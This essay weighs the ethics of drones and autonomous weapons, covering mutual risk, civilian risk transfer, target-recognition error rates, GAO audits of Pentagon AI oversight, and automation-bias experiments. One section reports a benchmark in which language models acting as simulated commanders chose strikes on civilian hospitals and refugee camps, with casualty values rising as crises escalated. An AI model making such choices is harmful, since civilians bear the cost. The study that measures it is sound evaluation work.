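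Kaempf argues in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that soldiers need special permission to kill, because killing is normally murder. The enemy's guilt cannot provide it, since ordinary soldiers on both sides fight because their governments sent them. Kaempf concludes that the permission comes from mutual risk, with each soldier defending himself against the other. A side that can kill without any danger of dying is no longer acting in self-defence, so it loses that permission.

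Kahn argues that the side whose soldiers are safe should then act like a police force. Police may use lethal force only against someone who poses an imminent threat, so they may not bomb a barracks full of sleeping people. They try to arrest particular wrongdoers.

Strawser replies that a soldier fighting for a just cause has no duty to the other side to share the danger. This argument works only if soldiers on the two sides are not moral equals, but Kaempf assumes they are. It is also little help in practice, because nearly every army believes its cause is just.

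A better reply is that soldiers often kill to defend other people, whichever side's cause is just. An enemy gunner may pose no threat to a drone pilot ten kilometres away but a serious threat to the thirty soldiers in the tree line. It would be odd if the pilot were allowed to defend them only after moving within the gunner's range. Simpson argues that a version of the paradox survives even on a theory that permits killing only in defence against an unjust threat, because superior technology can make the threat negligible. That seems right for a war in which one side can hardly hurt anybody, but such cases are far fewer than those in which an individual pilot is safe.

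Requiring mutual risk would also rule out many practices that armies have long accepted, such as sniping, ambushes and long-range artillery. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's description of drones as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving soldiers away from their enemies. Germany was already using remote-controlled boats with a range of about 12 miles in the First World War. Kaempf claims that the law, too, rests on mutual risk, but this is doubtful. Olsthoorn discusses the poet Robert Graves, who declined to shoot a bathing enemy soldier. Graves's restraint may have been admirable, but the law did not require it.

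Simpson himself objects that Kahn's remedy undermines itself. Suppose a weaker army has gathered in a camp near the border but has not yet attacked. A state that restricts itself to policing must either wait for the attack or send people in to make arrests. Either choice puts its soldiers in danger again, which removes the reason for policing. Simpson also expects such a conflict to last longer and kill more people on both sides.

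He thinks the objection fails, however, if technology can protect soldiers while they make arrests. He is writing about enhanced soldiers, but ground robots raise the same possibility. The Lowy Institute reported that Russian troops surrendered during the 3rd Assault Brigade's all-robot operation in July 2025, with no Ukrainian casualties. A machine with nobody aboard can come close and risk being shot at first, so its operator has less excuse for killing someone who might surrender. This part of Kahn's argument is worth keeping as a reason for people who are safe to show restraint.

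Few wars have been riskless for long. Kaempf notes that no American died in combat in the 1999 Kosovo war, and that only eight of the 40 American soldiers who died in Afghanistan between October 2001 and March 2002 died in combat. But he also puts American military deaths in Afghanistan at 1,961 by August 2012. He considers this low by historical standards, and it may be, but soldiers were still at risk. In Ukraine, both armies use drones and both lose soldiers to them.

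### Whether safer wars start more easily

A government that expects none of its soldiers to die may be quicker to use force. Simpson reports a related argument by the philosopher Jai Galliott that war must be a last resort, and a state with an enormous technological advantage will nearly always have some other option. Schwarz and Dorsey, two academics writing in Asia Times in 2026, add that autonomous weapons could give leaders false confidence, encourage pre-emptive attacks and escalate a conflict because of a sensor error.

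Strawser replies that any military advantage makes war more tempting by making success more likely, and that drones are no different. But the problem remains even if other weapons share it. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics*, an essay on remotely piloted aircraft, attributes many complaints about drones to a dislike of air war in general, yet it treats moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences, as a concern specific to these aircraft. Others think a lower threshold for going to war could be good. According to Simpson, the philosophers Beauchamp and Savulescu argued in 2013 that drones would make states more willing to carry out justified humanitarian interventions.

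The best evidence for the worry that drones make states more willing to use force is that states have used them where they would probably not have sent anyone. Olsthoorn gives the example of targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen, where using crewed aircraft was not an option. A drone strike may kill fewer civilians than a bombing raid, but it kills more than doing nothing would. Nobody can observe how many strikes a government would have ordered without drones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

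The objection is compatible with Strawser's conclusion. Suppose a government would order ten air strikes without drones, each killing two civilians, but thirty with drones, each killing one. Every commander has chosen the better weapon for the mission, but civilian deaths have risen from 20 to 30. The fault lies with whoever ordered the extra missions, and keeping pilots in danger would be a strange way to restrain that person. Still, a legislature deciding whether to buy drones should consider the extra missions.

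### Moving the danger to civilians

The sociologist Martin Shaw used the term "risk transfer" for the way Western armies protect their own people at the expense of the local population. The usual example is Kosovo, where NATO lost nobody to enemy fire and about 500 civilians died. Olsthoorn reports that about 35% of the bombs and missiles were guided, and quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook's remark that precision would have been higher if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews.

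The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must avoid aiming at civilians and must also try to reduce civilian deaths, accepting danger to themselves, within limits, to do so. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) objects that in wars where fighters and civilians are mixed, the traditional view leaves soldiers carrying all the risk and denies them their right to life. Both views require knowing how much danger a choice moves between soldiers and civilians, but as the philosopher Jeff McMahan points out, these trade-offs involve probabilities that nobody can know with even approximate precision.

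Drones might remove the trade-off between protecting pilots and protecting civilians. An uncrewed aircraft can fly low without endangering a pilot, so the operator and the civilians may both be safer than with a high-flying jet. Olsthoorn argues that insisting on a crewed aircraft would only prove the pilot's valour if it put the local population at greater risk. If he is right about the facts, his argument fully answers Walzer.

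Whether drones harm fewer civilians is disputed. Strawser cited statistics in which drones killed far fewer civilians per combatant killed than conventional forces did. But Lewis and Holewinski, in *Changing of the Guard* (2013), reported that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. They relied on classified military data, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. Both findings could be true, because the first is based on civilian deaths per combatant killed and the second on the chance of civilian casualties per strike. Neither supports a general claim that drones are safer for civilians. That depends on who is flying the drone, what they know about the people below and what the army would have done otherwise.

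### What operators see, and what it does to them

Another objection is that distance dulls judgement. After many therapy sessions with Vietnam veterans, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described "numbed warfare", in which the enemy becomes a blip on a screen and the person firing gets no sense of having killed a human being. Peter Singer's book *Wired for War* quotes a drone pilot in Qatar who compared the work to a video game.

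Peter Lee, a military researcher and former air force chaplain, studied British Reaper crews. According to Olsthoorn, Lee found that physical distance does not automatically bring emotional distance, and that the crew of a low-flying jet may be more detached than a Reaper crew. This makes sense, because a jet passes over in seconds, while a drone crew may watch one man for days and see him with his children.

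The effect on judgement depends on whom the drone replaces. Its operator probably notices more than a jet pilot does, but less than a soldier standing in the road, who can hear an argument, ask a driver what he is carrying or see that somebody wants to surrender. The drone is therefore likely to improve judgement if the platoon leader would otherwise have called in a jet, but it could easily make judgement worse if the leader would have sent a patrol to knock on the farmer's door.

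Wood and Rebera argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) that a targeting system may correctly identify someone as an enemy combatant and still miss a reason not to attack, because its designers cannot train it on every factor that might matter. A person can respond to something that no rule anticipated. On their account, a remote operator can therefore still contribute judgement that an autonomous weapon cannot. The argument is philosophical, and they do not measure how often people under pressure exercise this judgement.

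Watching for long periods also harms the operators, who see the results of their strikes in detail and then go home to their families. Some develop post-traumatic stress or moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or witnessed something that feels wrong.

Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Between October 2003 and December 2011, the drone pilots had 25.0 new mental-health diagnoses or spells of counselling per 1,000 person-years, compared with 15.9 for the pilots of crewed aircraft. After the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental-health problems, the drone pilots' rate was only 1.1 times as high, a difference that chance could explain. Pilots in both groups may hide symptoms for fear of losing permission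 to fly, so the true rates are probably higher.

On this evidence, remote pilots suffer about as much psychological harm as other pilots and much less physical harm. They need looking after, but the psychological harm is hardly a reason to put them back in the cockpit. Strawser suggests basing them in the theatre of war to make the contrast with home life less jarring, though they would then lose some of the safety he argues for. The results may not apply to Ukrainian crews, who work much closer to the enemy.

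### Resupply, scouting and remote strikes

Strawser's argument fits resupply best. Nobody aims a weapon, so Kahn's paradox does not arise and there is no target to misjudge. Drivers also face severe danger. According to the Lowy Institute, Ukrainian losses on supply and evacuation runs were so heavy in 2025 that units ran short of pick-up trucks. The argument depends mainly on the supplies arriving. Where most UGVs fail to get through, a commander who relies on them protects the drivers but leaves the soldiers at the front without water. The duty also weakens when the cargo is a wounded person, who then bears the risk of the machine failing.

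The argument is nearly as good for scouting. A drone can show what is behind a wall without a soldier having to go there, and it often shows more than a patrol would see. But a scout on foot can talk to people, and a commander may rely on a clear picture to answer questions that only a conversation could. If that mistake leads to an attack, the people in the picture are harmed.

All the objections apply to remote strikes, so the conditions matter here. The army must be justified in carrying out the mission anyway, and the operator must have a good enough view, enough time and the authority to refuse. If a strike meets these conditions, exposing the operator to danger seems to benefit no one. The operator's safety does not justify a strike that fails to meet them.

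### How much protection autonomy adds

Strawser confined his argument to weapons with a human in or on the loop, and recommended that Western nations ban fully autonomous ones. He did not accept that developing remote-controlled drones must lead to autonomous weapons. Jamming has since given armies a strong reason to make drones autonomous, though he can still argue that they have a choice.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, extends the principle to the weapons that Strawser excluded. It argues that states must deploy autonomous weapons once these obey the laws of war as well, on average, as systems with a human in the loop, because deploying them would reduce the lethal, moral and psychological risks to a state's own troops and there is no other feasible way to do so.

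Protecting soldiers is a weak argument for autonomous targeting if the operator is already out of the enemy's reach. Suppose a pilot over the target has a 1 in 100 chance of dying on each mission, and a crew at a distant base has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Remote control has already removed 99.9% of the risk, and autonomy can remove at most the remaining 0.1%.

As for moral and psychological risk, an operator who never chooses a target may suffer less distress. But somebody still switches the weapon on, and killing the wrong person is no less wrong because nobody watched. Armies can also reduce psychological harm with shorter shifts, better care and fewer doubtful missions. Matching average human performance is also a low standard, because two systems may make the same number of mistakes when only one lets a person stop the attack if a child runs into the road.

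The case for autonomy is much stronger when the enemy can reach the operator. According to the Lowy Institute, the zone in which drones hunt people and vehicles in Ukraine had grown by 2025 to as far as 15 to 20 kilometres from the front, so the UGV operator in a basement less than ten kilometres from the front was working inside it. An enemy who cannot shoot down every drone has good reason to look for the crew, the launch site and the radio link. If an infantry assault carries a 1 in 100 chance of death for each soldier and a crew near the front faces 1 in 500, remote control removes only 80% of the risk. Autonomy could reduce the remaining risk by letting the crew launch the weapon, switch off the radio and leave. It might also require fewer people, though somebody would still have to bring up the machines, load them and repair them.

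Jamming endangers others besides the crew. If the platoon's attack drone loses its link while enemy infantry are advancing on the tree line, thirty soldiers lose its protection. A drone that could complete the attack without a link might save them, and a commander with a duty to protect them cannot dismiss that possibility.

But Strawser's principle also requires the commander to look for other ways to protect operators. Fibre-optic cable resists jamming, and a crew can put its antenna some distance from its shelter. Last-mile steering deals with jamming in the final stretch while still letting a person choose the target. Cables snag and break, however, and last-mile steering requires the person to see the target before the link fails. Autonomous selection adds protection only in cases these methods do not cover. No published figures show how many such cases there are, or how many operators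 autonomous selection would save.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson (not the critic of Kahn) and Müller (2015) offer a useful test for those cases. They argue that the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some of them will. A weapon that searches for tanks in an empty strip of fields could protect the platoon and its drone crew with little risk to anyone else. The same weapon searching for trucks on a village road would protect the same people by endangering the villagers.

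Keeping radio silence to hide the crew would also lose the advantage of a calm operator. Wood and Rebera warn that once a weapon is out of range of its link, there may be nobody who can stop a mistaken attack. Radio silence has the same effect. The crew would be safer, but if a bus turned onto the road after the launch, the passengers' lives would depend on whether the software could tell a bus from a military truck.

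## Tests and audits of target recognition

Engineers can measure how well software distinguishes a bus from a military truck, at least under test conditions. People easily misread the results, partly because the score the software gives with each label looks like a probability but often isn't one.

### From picture to label

Each frame from the scout drone's camera is a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness at every point. Recognition software usually feeds these numbers into a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable weights. Engineers run the network on thousands of pictures that people have labelled, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the score of the correct label. Early stages of the trained network respond to edges and patches of colour, and later stages respond to combinations such as wheels below a flat cargo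 bed. The network then draws a box round a likely object and gives it a raw score for each class in the training data.

One common design turns the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. The software raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the total. If an object's raw scores are 4 for "military truck", 2 for "civilian lorry" and 1 for "bus", the percentages are about 84, 11 and 4.

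Only the gaps between the raw scores affect this result. Suppose the drone sees a combine harvester, which never appeared in its training pictures. The harvester looks little like any of the three classes, so its raw scores are low, say 1, −1 and −2. The gaps are the same as before, so the screen again shows "military truck, 84%". Engineers can add a class for "other", or check whether about 84% of the objects given that label and percentage are military trucks. But the result of that check applies only to scenes like the ones they used.

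### Thresholds and false alarms

The software raises an alarm when the score for "military truck" passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. Sensitivity is the share of real military vehicles that the software flags. The false-positive rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. The platoon leader mostly needs to know the precision, because the leader has to decide whether to believe each alarm.

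Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under a drone and 50 of them are military. Software that catches 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, so precision is 32%. The software's overall accuracy of 90% is misleading, because a program that never raised an alarm would score 95%.

Precision also depends on where the drone is flying. In an assembly area where half the vehicles are military, 90% of the same software's alarms would be right. On a village road where only 5 in 1,000 vehicles are military, about 4% of its alarms would be right. An army could test the software in the assembly area and then use it unchanged on the village road. The same arithmetic applies to software that scores people, such as Israel's Lavender system.

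Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. These invented figures show what might happen with the original 1,000 vehicles.

| Threshold | Military vehicles caught | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 1 | 228 | 18% |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| High | 30 | 20 | 19 | 61% |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. A low threshold is sensible for planning the UGV's route, because a false alarm causes only a detour. It would be a terrible choice for nominating targets, since even the high threshold leaves 19 civilian vehicles among 49 alarms. The high threshold also misses 20 military vehicles that might be on their way to attack the platoon. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore already weighed the platoon's safety against the villagers', and may be an engineer who has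 never met either group.

### Weather, decoys and unfamiliar places

Snow hides the edges and colours that a network relies on, so real trucks may score below the threshold and sensitivity falls. An inflatable tank scores highly because it has the right shape, but attacking it usually wastes a weapon without killing a civilian. In an unfamiliar region, farmers may drive old army lorries, which raises the false-positive rate. Because each condition changes a different measure of performance, no standard correction can turn accuracy on a summer test range into an estimate of accuracy in war.

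The best-known published comparison of software with human analysts shows how much weather can affect accuracy. It concerns Maven, a US project begun in 2017 that finds objects in imagery and video. Maven also directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's figure fell to around 30% in snow.

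Those figures are now old. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence made the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record, and effectively the backbone of the effort to connect all the US services' sensors and weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison with analysts. Engineers have had more than two years to work on the gap and may well have closed it, but outsiders have no way to check.

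Even in 2024 the comparison was incomplete. The percentages appear to measure sensitivity, and they don't show how many civilian vehicles Maven or the analysts mistook for tanks. They also don't account for speed, which is the main reason to use the software. If Maven searched pictures containing 1,000 tanks, it would find about 600. Analysts with time for only a fifth of those pictures might find 168. Maven would be more useful despite being less accurate, but searching five times as many pictures also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to check.

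### Drones that hold a target after the link fails

Last-mile guidance needs a different measurement, because a person has already picked the target and the software only has to stay on it. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. In an earlier paper, from 2025, it put the success rate at 10–20% for ordinary attack drones and around 70–80% for drones with autonomous guidance. At those rates, a crew would need five to ten ordinary drones for each hit, or one or two guided ones.

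That would be a very large gain. Some gain is plausible because jamming near the target brings down a drone that depends on its operator. But CSIS, a policy institute, did not fly the drones itself. The rates appear to come from people who make or use them, and no independent trial seems to be public. A fair trial would send both kinds of drone against similar targets under the same jamming and count every launch. Otherwise the guided drones may look better because skilled crews fly them, or because crews launch them only when the camera has a clear view.

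The claimed success rates also measure only whether the drone hits the target a person chose. If the crew locks the drone onto a farmer's lorry by mistake, destroying the lorry counts as a success. The tracking box can also slide from a truck to a bus that overtakes it. The claimed rates come with no figure for how often the box ends up on the wrong vehicle, which is the number that matters for civilians.

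### Ten Pentagon projects

Outsiders rarely get error rates for military software, but they can sometimes find out whether anyone is checking for errors. At the Senate's request, GAO examined how the Department of Defense applies "responsible AI", the department's term for efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the project descriptions were current through March 2026.

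The Russian newspaper AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники* lists several Pentagon AI projects, and target recognition is prominent among them. The army wants sensors on its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle to detect and track enemy drones, and the navy is putting target recognition on uncrewed boats. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with their commanders. Special Operations Command is developing software that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together.

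Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the project "in an operational environment", and four said they had not. The four may be the more worrying group, because testing is supposed to find risks and a team that has found none has probably not looked very hard yet. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story from October 2026, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some projects were at an early stage, which is a more innocent explanation for some of the four.

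Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know. This matters for target recognition because software that passes its tests in summer could lose half its sensitivity in the first snow, and the army would find out only if somebody compared the labels with what was really there.

Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's six responsible-AI tenets, which cover areas including oversight, verification and monitoring. Requirements state what a buyer wants from a developer, so leaving the tenets out could give the developer little reason to measure, for instance, false alarms on local lorries. The teams were not necessarily breaking a rule, however, because the tenets come from a 2021 memo, which Czyz pointed out is weaker than a formal department instruction.

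Results were better on formal oversight. EconoTimes reports that every component had taken at least one governance step, nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to start oversight activities.

Ten projects are under 3% of the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO cautioned that they cannot represent the rest. The answers also came from officials who were involved in building the systems and had some reason to make their projects look good, so their admissions are more believable than their assurances. The officials mostly described procedures, and a project could have an oversight body and a monitoring plan but still use software whose alarms are right 32% of the time.

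### Who does the checking

The Responsible AI Division, the central office meant to help these teams, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of work on responsible AI, and 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

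A working council meant to help the Pentagon's components solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the break. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explains that GAO recommended a formal charter for the council, partly because the Pentagon might not otherwise resolve problems such as inconsistent readings of its own guidance. GAO also recommended that the Pentagon address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

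This problem is about accountability as well as technology. At a hearing in May 2025, the Republican congressman Don Bacon complained that the department had plenty of senior officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". If nobody was monitoring the software when it mislabelled the farmer's lorry, an investigator would want to know whose job that was. The developer, the service that bought the software and the central office could each say it was another's.

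Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth would put speed ahead of much of this checking. He argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has a point about some of the projects. If a sensor that warns an XM30 crew of approaching drones spends another year in review, crews go without the warning, and a false alarm does them little harm. The argument is much weaker for software that nominates targets, where errors harm other people. GAO does not see checking and speed as opposed, and argues that soldiers will adopt a system faster if they have good reason to trust it.

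### Language models in simulated command

A commander might also ask a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to suggest targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three publicly available models on this task: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. All three companies had contracts with the Pentagon.

Drinkall set up an air conflict among six invented countries. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, and each country took three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy and strikes on military targets. It also offered five "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian ones, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model ran 30 simulations, ten in each of three regional settings, and Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian targets.

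| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | 95% confidence interval | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 2.03 to 4.91 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 | About one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.69 | About one-sixth |

The intervals are wide, and for the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically reliable. The models chose dual-use targets far more often, about 15 to 17 times per simulation, with no reliable difference between models. Such strikes can be lawful, but they need a careful assessment of the harm to civilians.

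As with target recognition, how high the rate looks depends on the denominator. A full simulation contains 252 actions. LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in about 1.4% of its actions, but two-thirds of its simulated wars included at least one attack on a site such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

The models also chose targets with higher estimated casualties as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, by averaging the casualties from three real attacks on similar places. The average value of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall warns that the values are rough and useful only for comparison.

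The models sometimes chose the hospital even though the menu listed it as a civilian hospital, so perfect cameras and labels would not have prevented those choices. An army that tests only its labelling software would miss this kind of failure.

It is less clear how well the results apply to real command posts. No officer reviewed the models' choices, and no human players went through the same scenario for comparison. The companies have since released newer models. Scale AI has already adapted an earlier LLaMA model for military planning. Drinkall thinks it plausible that bad tendencies would survive retraining for military use, but the benchmark did not test any adapted models. Its most useful finding is probably that the models differed so much under identical conditions, because a procurement officer who swaps one for another may be changing the risk to civilians without realising it.

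### What the tests miss

The pictures in a test stay the same from one run to the next, but an enemy who keeps losing trucks will change how they look. If enemy crews start covering their trucks with farm tarpaulins, the software's sensitivity will fall, and engineers might retrain it on pictures of military trucks under tarpaulins. The retrained software detects these trucks again, but it also gives higher scores to farmers' lorries. This puts civilians in more danger, which a retest on the original pictures would not show.

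Updates can cause problems even when the enemy isn't trying to deceive the system. For example, a new version might raise sensitivity from 92% to 97% in clear weather but lower it from 60% to 40% in snow. If only one test picture in twenty shows snow, overall sensitivity still rises from about 90% to 94%, even though the update would make the system worse for a platoon operating in snow. The platoon's drone crew may also have spent several months learning when to distrust the old version, and much of that experience would no longer apply. Directive 3000.09 requires testing, but someone still has to decide how much of it to repeat after each update.

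Reliability can also decline even if the software hasn't changed. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO noted concerns that vendors may train models on flawed data and that performance may degrade over time. CSIS wants armies to analyse performance systematically after missions, which is sensible but difficult. If the software misses a truck, there may be no record of it. If the crew destroys a farmer's lorry, the log may list it as a military truck, and anyone who later trains or tests software on that log will count the mistake as a correct answer.

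Most importantly, a test of the software alone cannot show how well the software and its operator perform together. In the earlier example, 45 of the 140 alarms were real targets. Suppose the operator approves 40 of these and, using good independent evidence such as a radio intercept or a second camera, rejects 80% of the 95 false alarms. The 59 approvals would then include 19 civilian vehicles, so 68% would be correct.

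But the operator may have only the picture that the software used. The civilian vehicles that triggered an alarm are the ones that look most military, so they are likely to mislead a person too. If the operator rejects only 40% of them, 57 civilian vehicles are approved for attack, three times as many as in the previous case, although the software's error rates are the same. Only 41% of the approvals are then right. Automation bias could make the result worse. To learn which case is closer to the truth, an army would have to test the operator and the software together, with the time and information they would have in a real attack.

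## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

If targeting software mislabels a farmer's lorry as a military vehicle, the driver's life may depend on whether the operator believes it. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure how readily people defer to a machine's judgement over their own, mostly in experiments with volunteers at a computer. The results vary widely and seem to depend at least as much on the task as on the people.

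### When following advice is a mistake

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, such as a false "military truck" label (an error of commission), or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. It can be just as deadly, because a platoon leader who dismisses a correct "civilian car" label may attack a family.

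Taking a machine's advice is often sensible, so researchers can't measure bias just by counting how often people take it. Suppose the platoon leader, working alone, classifies 60% of vehicles correctly, while the software gets 80% right and makes its mistakes independently. The two will disagree on 44 vehicles in every 100, and the software will be right on 32 of them, so the leader should usually accept its answer. If the software gets only 50% right, they will disagree on 50 vehicles and the software will be right on only 20 of them, so the leader should usually reject its answer.

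Researchers typically vary how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). A more exact method is to record a person's answer, show them advice, and let them answer again. Someone who abandons a right answer for wrong advice has shown automation bias, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice has shown algorithm aversion. These labels are a little harsh, because a person who was only guessing and followed an adviser with a good reputation may have reasoned well and been unlucky.

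### Nine countries and one aircraft test

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used this method in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds without it.

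After each answer in the real rounds, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description did not indicate the adviser's accuracy.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts people about half the time, so if participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had agreed with, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

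Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people knew about AI. They combined quiz answers, experience with AI tools and exposure to the subject into one index, then estimated how likely people were to change their answer on an algorithm's advice. The probability was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge trust it about the right amount.

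The curve alone can't establish this, because it includes both sensible and foolish changes. The drop to 16% might mean that knowledgeable people judged the advice better, or only that they were more stubborn. Another result favours the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But very few people were near the top of the index, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

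A more basic problem is that participants averaged 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 50%. Most could barely do the task, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser supposedly trained for it.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They had invited 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These people came from all nine countries, so the study doesn't compare cadets with the American public. They had also taken the test in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the cadets had had three more years to get used to AI.

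| Measure | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The paper also gives lower rates of changed answers, 11.6% and 6.5%, for what appears to be the same comparison. By either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often.

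Cadets were also more selective than the comparison group about which advice they followed. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in training, but whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference. Neither distinction significantly affected the comparison group. Cadets were more positive than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful about its accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by seven points.

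The difference in automation bias is probably real, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. However, the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors.

The results on algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. For the cadets, that is 229 of 516 rounds. But only about half of those rounds, some 258, can have had correct advice. Cadets who were guessing would have started with a wrong answer in about 130 of these, and cadets performing at their practice accuracy would have done so in nearer 60. The count of 229 seems to include rounds in which the cadet was right, the algorithm agreed, and the cadet had nothing to change. If so,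 the figure is almost no evidence of aversion.

The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they say they cannot prove it. Cadets learn about military technology and about working with AI, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with well under 1% of the original sample. But West Point also selects its students, the cadets were mostly men while the comparison group was mostly women, and the cadets all knew they might one day use such systems in combat. In the combined sample, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice after controlling for whether they were cadets. The researchers tested only for a straight-line effect, so this result doesn't refute the curve found in the earlier experiment. The value of AI training remains unproven, and an army could test it by randomly assigning half of a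 class to receive the training.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The test could detect errors of commission but not of omission, and a person who keeps an answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the machine. They want to repeat the study with sergeants and mid-career officers.

Medical research gives some reason to doubt that expertise is enough to protect people from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. However,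 *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did a task from their own work, and more common among paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

The radiologists may have erred because they had seen a run of correct suggestions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If an army improves its labelling software, its operators might therefore check less carefully and catch fewer of the errors that remain.

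### Simulated decisions to kill

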